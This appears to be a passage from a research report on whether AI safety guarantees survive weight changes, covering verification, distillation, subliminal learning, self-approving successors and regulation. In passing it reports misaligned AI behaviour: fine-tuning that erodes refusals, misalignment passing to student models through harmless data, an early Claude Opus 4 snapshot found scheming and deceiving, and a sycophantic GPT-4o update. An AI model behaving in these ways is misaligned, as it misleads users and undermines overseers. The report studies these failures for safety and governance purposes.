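The cases together cover every input, and IVAN computes new bounds for each one, so the result is sound however much the weights have changed. IVAN uses the old proof only as a plan for the new one. In a small worked example, checking the changed network from scratch took nine bound calculations, while IVAN needed three.

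On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a fresh check for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft collision avoidance networks. In the best case, it reduced 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The gain depends on how much the weights changed, as the results for five image classifiers show:

| Change to the weights | Speed relative to a fresh check |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 16 bits | 1.87 to 4.43 times |
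| Rounding to 8 bits | 1.25 to 2.02 times |
| Random changes of 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 times |
| Random changes of 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 times |
| Random changes of 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 times |

With changes of 10%, IVAN was slower than a fresh check for four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights.

Ugare and colleagues also prove a result that covers some updates in advance. If only the last layer changes, the old set of cases still proves the property as long as the change is small enough. For a limit on a single output, the change may have a length of up to

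proved margin ÷ η

where η is an upper bound on the length of the vector that enters the last layer. We can apply this to the toy model by treating b as the weight on a constant input of 1. The margin is 0.03 and η is √2, so the change may have a length of up to 0.0212. Moving both weights by 0.015 gives exactly this length. The result is a disc of safe weights that contains our earlier box and touches its corners.

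Another way to reuse a proof is to store a template, a set of ranges for the values at a middle layer that provably leads to the right answer. If the ranges for a new problem fit inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. If those layers have changed, the verifier must first prove the template again for the new weights. Ugare and two colleagues used templates for changed networks in 2022, but only with incomplete verifiers and certain kinds of specification.

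Templates don't always save time, even when the network stays the same. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that always using them at the same layers made some checks up to 14% slower. Their program first tries 200 sample problems, then uses templates only where they seem likely to save time. It was 1.13 times as fast on average as the fixed approach.

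A verifier can also record combinations of ReLU states that it has found to be impossible. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses these "conflicts" to make later checks up to 1.9 times as fast, but its soundness proof only covers checks on the same network. Changing the weights can make an impossible combination possible. For example, if x is at most 0.92, the unit ReLU(x − 0.94) always outputs 0, but rounding 0.94 to 0.9 makes the unit ReLU(x − 0.9), which is positive at x = 0.92. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) therefore rechecks each conflict on the quantized or pruned network before using it.

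Finding a failure quickly matters too, since an update may have broken the property. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* that their program, Olive, clearly outperforms earlier methods when a counterexample exists and matches IVAN when the property holds.

### Architectures that ensure a property for all weights

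A designer can sometimes avoid checking updates by choosing an architecture in which no weights can violate the property. The toy model with a built-in cap is one example. Another is f(x) = eᵃx + b, whose output rises with x for every a and b because eᵃ is always positive. Fine-tuning, rounding or averaging the weights of several such models can't change this. But the model also can't represent any function that falls as x rises, even if one would fit the data better.

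Larger networks can have the same property. If a ReLU network allows only nonnegative weights between its units, raising an input can never lower the output. This suits a model in which, say, a higher dose should never lower the predicted effect.

Some architectures give similar guarantees with fewer restrictions on the weights. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi, 2026) describes a layer that divides a fixed amount of a resource among competitors. Suppose there are 1.5 units in total, f of them are free, and each competitor has a capacity of 1 unit and fills a fraction f/(1 + f) of it. With one competitor, f + f/(1 + f) = 1.5, so f is 1 and the competitor is half full. With two, f falls to about 0.69 and each is about 41% full. The researchers prove that, throughout training, adding a competitor always leaves less for the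 others.

The proof covers only the direction of the effect. In an application to how small RNA molecules suppress genes, the model predicted 0.71 where the measured value was 0.5. The guarantee also depends on how the competitors interact. In a version with two linked pools, a change meant to reduce unwanted effects can increase them.

Architecture can also prevent forgetting. A developer can give each task its own branch of the network and leave the old branches' weights unchanged when adding a new one. A proof about an old branch then remains valid. But as Wołczyk and colleagues point out, the system has to know which task each input belongs to. If it sends an input to the wrong branch, the proof about the right branch doesn't apply to the answer.

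## What would a guarantee for every descendant require?

No single developer controls a typical lineage. One company releases a checkpoint, another fine-tunes it, and someone else merges the result with a third model. A guarantee for every descendant has to cover all of these models, including those that nobody has made yet. Since there is no limit on the number of steps, the natural form is a proof by induction: the first model has the property and every step preserves it, so every later model has it too. Such a guarantee needs five parts:

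1. A specification P that still makes sense for later models.
2. A proof that the first checkpoint, θ₀, meets P.
3. A stated set of permitted steps.
4. A proof that each permitted step preserves P, whichever model with P it starts from.
5. Evidence that every step people actually took was a permitted one.

Part 4 requires more than claim (d), which covers only changes to θ₀. Take the toy model f(x) = wx + b again, with w = 0.66, b = 0.26 and a limit of 0.95. Raising either w or b by 0.03 brings the highest output to exactly 0.95, so each change alone keeps θ₀ within the limit, but making both brings the output to 0.98. Rounding both weights *down* to one decimal never raises b or w + b, so any model within the limit stays within it, however often people repeat the step.

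*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an open problem for systems that keep updating themselves. Updates that pass verification individually may be unsafe in combination, especially when weights, tools and permissions change together.

We can also make part 4 true by permitting only steps whose result passes a sound check of P, like Leroy's validator for compilers, but then every descendant needs its own check.

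### Testing the five parts on one chain

Suppose a company releases a language model that refuses to help with cyberattacks. A hospital fine-tunes it on medical notes, and a hobbyist averages the hospital's model with one that writes code. Someone else rounds the resulting weights to 4 bits, and a provider deploys the model in an app that can run commands.

The specification "refuses to help with cyberattacks" makes sense for all these models, but it is too vague to prove. Exact specifications often depend on details that later steps change. For example, the proofs about small sentence classifiers covered lists of 30 numbers that a separate language model produced. If someone replaces that language model, the same lists stand for different sentences. In the app, a specification about text answers doesn't cover the commands the model runs.

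Nobody can prove the refusal property for the first checkpoint either, so the company would have to rely on tests. It can easily write down the permitted steps, such as LoRA fine-tuning with certain settings, averaging with models on a list, and rounding with a named program. But it can't show that these steps preserve refusals. Fine-tuning on harmless data has made models comply with more unsafe requests, and rounding can make a model more or less safe.

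The evidence about which steps people took is stronger. Zero-knowledge proofs can cover some LoRA fine-tuning, secure hardware can attest to the rounding, and anyone who has both parents' files can repeat the averaging. If the hospital keeps no evidence, its model and everything derived from it fall outside the guarantee.

A developer could supply all five parts today for a small classifier. The specification would be accuracy on a fixed task, and the permitted steps would be those that end inside a certified box of weights. If the weights are public, anyone can check that each descendant is in the box.

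### How errors add up

If each step has a small chance of breaking P, a long chain of steps has a much larger chance of breaking it. When each step independently has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is about 63%. To keep that chance near 1%, each step's chance of failure must be about 0.01%. Testing whether a step is this reliable takes almost 30,000 runs without a failure, compared with 299 for a 1% chance.

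The guarantee must also cover every branch of the lineage. If each of the 143 models in the Qwen family from the first section had an independent 1% chance of lacking P, there would be a 76% chance that at least one lacked it.

Failures may not be independent. If every check has the same blind spot, failures cluster, so a lineage is more likely to have no failures than if they were independent, but a lineage with one failure probably has many. Whether or not failures are independent, the chance of at least one is at most the sum of the chances at each step. If each of 100 steps has a 0.01% chance of failure, the chance of any failure is at most 1%.

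The failure rate in that bound must be the rate among the updates people keep. Choosing the updates with the best scores can make this rate higher than the rate among all the updates they consider, as it can with training runs.

A property can also fail through the combined effect of several steps, even when each is too small to break it alone. Suppose each permitted step may move each weight of the toy model by up to 0.005, which raises the highest output by up to 0.01. The margin of 0.03 covers three such steps, but a fourth can break the limit. A fixed box around θ₀ avoids this because it limits the total change instead of the change per step, but it also prevents any descendant from moving far from the original.

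### Merging

A merged model has several parents, so the proof has to show that if *all* the parents have P, the merged model has it too. Averaging preserves P in the toy model because P requires b and w + b to be at most 0.95, and the average of numbers that are at most 0.95 is also at most 0.95. In the two-layer model f(x) = v·w·x, however, two safe parents had an unsafe average.

A certified box helps when models are merged by averaging, because the average of two points in a box is also in the box. Two teams could fine-tune the same checkpoint, project their results into the same box and average them without a new proof. But some merging methods add the parents' changes together, which can take the merged model outside the box. If each team raises both w and b by 0.015, each model reaches the limit of 0.95, and adding both teams' changes to the original gives 0.98, which is over the limit.

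The code-writing model in our chain comes from outside the lineage, so it needs its own proof of P, and the averaging argument must cover both models. A record of the lineage must therefore be a graph that includes every parent. Gong and colleagues add that the record should distinguish descendants that testers found unaffected from untested ones.

### Distillation and new architectures

A distilled student starts from its own weights, which can be far outside any box around the teacher's weights. If the architecture is different too, the two models' weights don't correspond. No proof about the teacher's weights carries over to the student, though some of the teacher's behavior may.

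Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tested this with a teacher whose original training included safety-related text throughout, and students whose original training was ordinary. In one version, a student imitated the teacher's answers. In another, called on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. All the models also received standard safety training. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems and measured how many harmful requests succeeded before and after.

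| Model (1.7 billion weights) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student without distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Student that imitated the teacher's answers | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student with on-policy distillation | 0.16% | 5.16% |

Both distilled students looked about as safe as the teacher before fine-tuning, and the difference appeared only afterward. A model can therefore meet P and still produce a descendant that doesn't after the next ordinary step in the lineage. For the induction to work, P has to include whatever makes the model withstand that step, which a test of the student's current behavior doesn't measure.

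The details of the distillation also matter. For a Llama student with three billion weights, the researchers had to match two different token vocabularies. One matching method gave a success rate of 11.57% after fine-tuning, while a cruder one gave 23.58%, worse than the 18.74% without distillation. "Distill from an approved teacher" is therefore too loose a description of a permitted step. For the 1.7-billion-weight student, the benefit disappeared when 20% or more of the later fine-tuning data were harmful. It then did no better than a student without distillation, while the teacher remained much safer.

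Shang and colleagues used the text-only teacher to train a model that also takes images. After fine-tuning on science questions, 8.82% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 33.26% for a version with only standard safety training. The experimental result is encouraging, but a specification written for the teacher would not cover images. A model with a new architecture needs a new specification and a new check, unless the architecture itself ensures P.

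### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it, a phenomenon called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, used this procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
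2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student, which starts as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about the animal.
4. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in up to 50.4%. With a different default system prompt, the figure reached 97.9%.

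A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose it has two weights, a and b, and two outputs: a number, n = a + b, and a liking for cats, c = a. A teacher and a student both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher to like cats raises its a to 1, so its number also becomes 1. The student is then trained only to match that number. Gradient descent raises both of its weights equally, to 0.5 each, which makes its number correct but also raises its liking for cats to 0.5.

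If the student's liking for cats were instead c = a − b, the same training would leave it at 0. Similarly, in real networks, the effect of a small weight change on the outputs depends on the starting weights. Cloud and colleagues' theory therefore assumed that the models shared a starting point, and they found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

Later work has weakened this condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. They counted how many students favored the teacher's animal more than every control did, and measured how far these students exceeded their matched controls. Most of the models had 160 million weights.

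| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median gain among these students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

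So a shared starting model makes the effect much stronger in this setting but isn't necessary. When students learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its numbers, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

The evidence is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. For example, a Qwen student with a cat-loving OLMo teacher chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. Tang and colleagues also acknowledge that their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that made the students worse at language.

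Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it depended on the rank of the LoRA matrices and disappeared when they trained all the weights, although Tang and colleagues found it with full training in a small model. It also depended on context. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only about 13% when the testers left out the standard instruction it had seen in training. This fragility means the effect occurs under fewer conditions, but it also makes the trait easier to miss, because a tester may use the wrong instruction.

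Testers can also look for the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teacher models a favorite color, animal or city and measured how much student models' preferences for 30 options grew. In 678 of 900 cases, some other option gained more than the teacher's favorite. For example, a teacher whose assigned favorite was emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald.

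More worrying traits can spread in the same way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Students that started from the same original model became misaligned too after training on harmless prompts, even when they wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only scored it. The data affected how much misalignment the students picked up, while the teacher determined which kinds of task the misalignment affected most. An aligned teacher could also restore good behavior in a misaligned student.

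Inspecting the training data is therefore not enough to permit a distillation step under a lineage guarantee. Tang and colleagues replaced the teachers' number lists with random numbers that matched only how often each teacher used each number, and in the Pythia models this kept 40% to 92% of the effect. A filter for words about animals would not catch that. The guarantee has to cover the teacher, and the records have to name every model that generated or scored training data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that research on subliminal learning has focused on a single round of distillation, so whether traits persist over several rounds still needs study.

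### When a system approves its own successor

So far, people have decided which steps to permit. A self-improving AI system might have to decide whether to permit its own successor, which raises a problem in logic.

Suppose a system takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action is safe. T might be Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) plus some facts about the world. The system considers building a successor that follows the same rule but finds better plans. It can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because it doesn't know what they will be. So it might try to reason: "My successor will take only actions that T proves safe. Whatever T proves is true. Therefore my successor's actions will be safe."

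The system can't use T to prove the middle sentence. Löb's theorem, from 1955, applies to any theory T strong enough to prove basic facts about its own proofs. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T proves φ. A theory that proved this conditional for every φ would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, "If T proves L, then φ":

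1. Suppose T proves L. T can check that proof, so it also proves "T proves L". Combining this with L gives a proof of φ. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
2. If T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ", it can join the two and prove "if T proves L, then φ".
3. But that is L, so T has proved L.
4. T can check this proof too, so it proves "T proves L", and with L this gives φ.

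Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied this to self-modifying AI. According to the announcement of their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, agents are "tiling" if they approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes their result that an agent can prove its successor's theory consistent only if that theory is weaker than its own, a limit known as the Löbian obstacle.

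For example, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "T₀ is consistent", let T₂ be T₁ plus "T₁ is consistent", and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 generations, the descendant uses T₀, and the sequence has no weaker theory for its successor. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, whereas self-improvement is supposed to make successors more capable.

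The obstacle affects only blanket approval of the successor's actions. If the successor provides a proof that one particular action is safe, the parent can check the proof and accept its conclusion.

### Ways around the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical solutions themselves. In one, the agent's theory includes a number k without specifying its value. The agent may trust its successor's proofs as long as k is above zero, but k falls by one with each generation. People outside the system can show that k may be as large as they like, so trust can last for any number of generations, but the agent itself can never prove that k will stay above zero.

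Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes arithmetic with an added notion of which statements a system may assert. This makes it possible to trust a successor that only proves theorems. Trusting a successor that may also act is much harder, so Weaver suggests that designers could forbid the successor to act, or limit which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

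Another proposal, in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, uses induction directly. A program X accepts a successor Y only if Peano arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. By design, X can't lose in one step, so Y can't either. X therefore can't lose in two steps, since it either continues safely or hands over to Y, and the same reasoning extends to any number of steps. X also accepts copies of itself. The argument assumes that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, but only its readers need to make this assumption, and X doesn't have to prove it.

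Others change what it means for an agent to believe something. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid this. The post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that an agent can believe in its logic without proving that the logic is sound. A reply objects that the logic and the belief together form a new system, which trusts the old logic but still doesn't trust itself.

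An agent can also avoid this problem by requiring only that its successor is *probably* right, because it then doesn't need the sentence that Löb's theorem rules out. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits this observation to Stuart Armstrong and sketches some first results. It studies agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it is in. Under certain assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

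The assumptions are strong. In the most developed result, each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also estimate the value of its best future action as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The conclusion is about stability rather than safety, because an agent with harmful goals could meet the same assumptions and keep those goals.

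The simplest reply is to have an outside verifier approve each update. A small, fixed program could check a proof that each new set of weights meets P, and people could use their own mathematics to establish that the program is sound. No system would then have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. This works only while the system can't replace the verifier. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the power to approve updates separate from the power to propose them, and having an authority that the update can't modify approve any changes to the evaluators. They also warn that a separate verifier can share the blind spots of the system it checks.

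An outside verifier still needs an exact specification and a proof to check against it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that a proof about a goal in the real world depends on assumed probabilities for what the agent will observe. If those are wrong, a dangerous successor can be approved on the basis of a valid proof. Today's language models lack an exact specification, and there is no proof for even the first checkpoint, which is a more immediate obstacle than Löb's theorem.

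## When do laws and developers require a changed model to be assessed again?

Regulators have to decide how to treat a changed model, even though nobody can prove that a language model keeps its safety properties. Their rules differ mainly in what they assess. EU and Californian law apply to a model across successive versions, while US medical regulators can approve a plan for future changes. European aviation guidance covers both the training process and the exact version that will be used in flight.

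### The EU's broad idea of "the same model"

The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Providers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Act presumes a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, which builds its general abilities. Anything the provider later does to it, before or after release, counts as development of the same model. The Commission chose this broad reading because distillation, quantization and merging make it hard to tell when a changed model has become a new one.

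So the legal "model" is a family of weight vectors, like F in claim (c), including versions that don't exist yet. This definition determines who is responsible for all of them, but it doesn't make a test of one version valid for the others. The Commission therefore expects providers to assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which providers can sign to show how they comply, also treats evaluations as an essential part of the whole lifecycle.

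Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A company that can neither find out nor estimate the original figure uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

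This threshold is far above the amount of training needed to weaken a safeguard. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data. If a model learned from 9 trillion tokens, a company fine-tuning all its weights would have to use about 3 trillion more to reach the threshold. The longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens, about 0.003% of those 9 trillion. Fraser and colleagues made models less safe with ordinary questions and answers.

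The Commission had other reasons for choosing a third. It expects a modification of that size to change what the model can do and to involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. It also thinks the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change would affect systemic risk, which seems to imply that the provider should anticipate the effects of smaller ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold now, and its *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below it.

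In principle, someone who removes a model's refusals with an hour of fine-tuning could become its provider, because the compute figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes systemic risk. But a company that looks only at the figure would conclude it has no duties as a provider. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

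A modifier who becomes a provider usually has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models.

### Borrowing evidence from a similar model

The Code of Practice also lets a provider rely on evidence about a different model. It normally requires independent outside evaluators to test a model with systemic risk. According to the online article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider can skip this step if it demonstrates that its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, which includes showing comparable benchmark performance. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a related exemption from publishing summaries of safety frameworks and model reports.

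This saves a lot of repeated work when a provider releases several nearly identical versions. But models with similar scores can still behave differently after further training. In the distillation experiments by Shang and colleagues, the best student model matched its teacher on safety until the researchers fine-tuned both on harmless data.

Small differences could also add up if each new model became the reference for the next. Comparing each new model with one that outsiders have tested would prevent this.

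### California lets developers draw the line

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", meaning models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The law requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If a developer and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, the report must also summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

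The law doesn't define "substantially modified". These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. Smaller frontier developers have to publish reports too, but don't have to publish how they make that decision.

An earlier Californian bill, *SB 1047*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would initially have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 30% of the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so it would have missed small but harmful modifications for the same reason as the EU's rule.

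A developer that writes its own criterion can choose a better one, such as promising a new assessment whenever an update raises the share of harmful requests that the model fulfills. It could also choose a criterion that its updates will rarely meet. SB 53 limits this freedom mainly by making the developer's choices public. Large developers must follow their published frameworks, may not make materially false statements about doing so, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

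The law adds together the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a developer can't stay under 10²⁶ operations by splitting the training into stages. But it seems not to cover a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

Developers don't have to issue a transparency report for a version they use only internally. But large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

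### Approving changes before anyone makes them

In the US, medical device manufacturers generally need a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which discourages updates. According to *AEGIS*, manufacturers generally lock the AI models in their devices once the devices are authorized, even though the models could continue to learn.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the agency reviews both together. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan contain:

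1. A description of the planned modifications.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them.
3. An assessment of their impact.

Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without another submission. The previous edition of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), says the protocol should set acceptance criteria in advance. If an update fails them, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Departing from the plan generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

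A plan resembles claim (d) because it names a set of changes U and a property P that must survive them, but nobody proves that every change in U preserves P. Instead, the manufacturer tests each updated model and keeps only those that pass. Leroy's validator similarly checks each compiled program, but it never accepts a bad translation, while a bad model can pass a test on a sample of patients by chance.

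### Fibresolve

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that reads chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Some of the researchers are affiliated with the company that makes Fibresolve. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024 along with a change control plan.

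The second version adds a transformer that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the transformer's output with that of the original network. The developers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
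| Patients without the disease cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan allowed version 2 to be at most 10 percentage points worse on either measure, and the intervals rule out a loss that large. They don't show that version 2 is better, although it correctly classified a net three more patients in each group.

If the plan had only compared each version with the last, a 10-point margin could have let three updates lower the detection rate from 41% to 11%. The plan prevents this by also requiring every version to meet the original endpoints, which include detecting more than 30% of cases. Similarly, when a manufacturer claims that a new device is equivalent to one with a plan, the FDA requires it to compare the new device with the version authorized before any changes under the plan.

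The approved set of changes allowed a new kind of network, which would lie outside any box around the old weights. The evidence for version 2 therefore comes entirely from testing. None of the 300 patients were in the training data, but the developers already knew how version 1 had performed on them. If they keep choosing updates that do well on the same patients, the results will gradually become less informative about new patients.

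After the update, Fibresolve still uses version 1 when a patient's lung capacity measurement is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. A regulator therefore has to keep track of both sets of weights.

### How widely manufacturers use such plans

Few AI-enabled medical devices have a change control plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025 had one (5.4%). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The researchers who found the lower share could not identify what keeps manufacturers from using these plans.

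One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses a proposal to add such plans to the EU's rules for medical devices, and argues that foreseeing the changes is often impossible for innovative AI devices. Under the current EU rules, the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell models that never change.

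The AI Act already has a similar mechanism for high-risk AI systems. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change during the first assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be. For example, "periodic retraining on new data" and "retraining on scans from these five hospitals, with these settings and this test" would permit very different sets of models.

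### The training process and the model that flies

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) combines an assessment of the training process with a check of the final file, an approach it calls learning assurance in its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Developers first set requirements for the data and the training, then check that they have met them. They also have to analyze how stable the training algorithm is when, for example, some training examples change or training starts from different random weights. This is the kind of evidence about the procedure that claim (b) needs.

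The model installed in an aircraft is usually a converted version of the trained model. EASA calls this version the inference model. Developers may have to quantize or prune the trained model to fit the aircraft's computer, which may also do arithmetic differently from the machines used in training. They must identify each step of the conversion and assess its effect, then test the inference model itself. For the toy model, this would mean testing the rounded weights as well as the original ones.

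The guidance covers only models that stay fixed after approval, so it doesn't allow an aircraft's model to keep learning in service. It's also only a step toward binding rules. But of the approaches discussed here, it comes closest to connecting evidence about a training process with evidence about one exact artifact.

### What developers test, and when

AI companies' own policies have mostly tied new assessments to gains in capability. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a full assessment when a model became notably more capable than the last one assessed. The threshold was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods also triggered an assessment.

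OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covered new frontier models and significant changes in how the company offered an existing one, such as releasing its weights. It also covered incremental updates and distilled models if their capabilities rose unexpectedly.

These triggers suit dangers that come from new abilities, such as helping to build weapons. They can miss an update that makes a model less careful without making it more capable, and the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too agreeable was an example of this kind of change.

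Even when a developer orders an assessment, the testers may not receive the version that users will get, because training often continues while they work. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested an early snapshot and advised against releasing it because of how often it schemed and deceived. Anthropic reported that the snapshot had been too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that later training had largely fixed this.

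Apollo's finding was therefore about a model that the public never received. The early result was bad, and the developer kept training. A good result would have been equally uninformative about the effects of the later training, but there would have been less pressure to test again. A system card can make such gaps visible by listing the hash of each tested snapshot and of the released weights.

### Safety cards that expire with the checkpoint

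Most people who download an open model rely on its model card, a document published alongside the weights. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a card, and 75.2% had fields about safety, but the warnings were often too general to check. A card might state that the model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test.

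The findings on a proposed safety card apply "only to this specific release and checkpoint". Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card. Distillation, merging and new safety training require a fresh evaluation. The card also has a section on the model's ancestry, which covers the models that generated its training data or scored its answers as well as those whose weights it inherited. This seems a sensible precaution given the findings on subliminal learning.

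The proposed card has fields for the model's name and version but not for a hash, so a reader can't confirm which checkpoint the findings are about. Chae and colleagues suggest cryptographically signing cards as future work. The card's recommended minimum test after fine-tuning is only a spot check of key scenarios. If a developer tries 50 harmful prompts and the model refuses them all, the true failure rate on such prompts could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence.

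The card is also voluntary. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have an incentive to report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by the sites that host models. Without these, a hobbyist can copy the original card to a modified model, and its safety claims will still look current.

### Choosing what to assess

Assessing every file gives the most precise evidence, since the results are about the weights that people will use, but the workload can be difficult to manage. If a company updates a model once a week and a full assessment takes three weeks, it needs three teams working in parallel, and by the time each report is ready, the company has released three newer versions. A developer who releases one model a year doesn't have this problem, nor does an aircraft maker whose model stays fixed.

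Treating all versions as one model, as the EU does, ensures that someone remains responsible for changes that nobody foresaw. It also lets the provider focus its tests on the updates that seem riskiest. But focusing tests this way works only if the provider can tell which updates are riskiest, and fine-tuning on harmless data has often weakened safeguards unexpectedly.

Approving a process takes the least work per update because one review can cover many future models, but the evidence for it is the weakest of the options. As with training runs, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of updates go wrong would take 299 independent successes. A single success, like Fibresolve's, rules out only failure rates above 95%.

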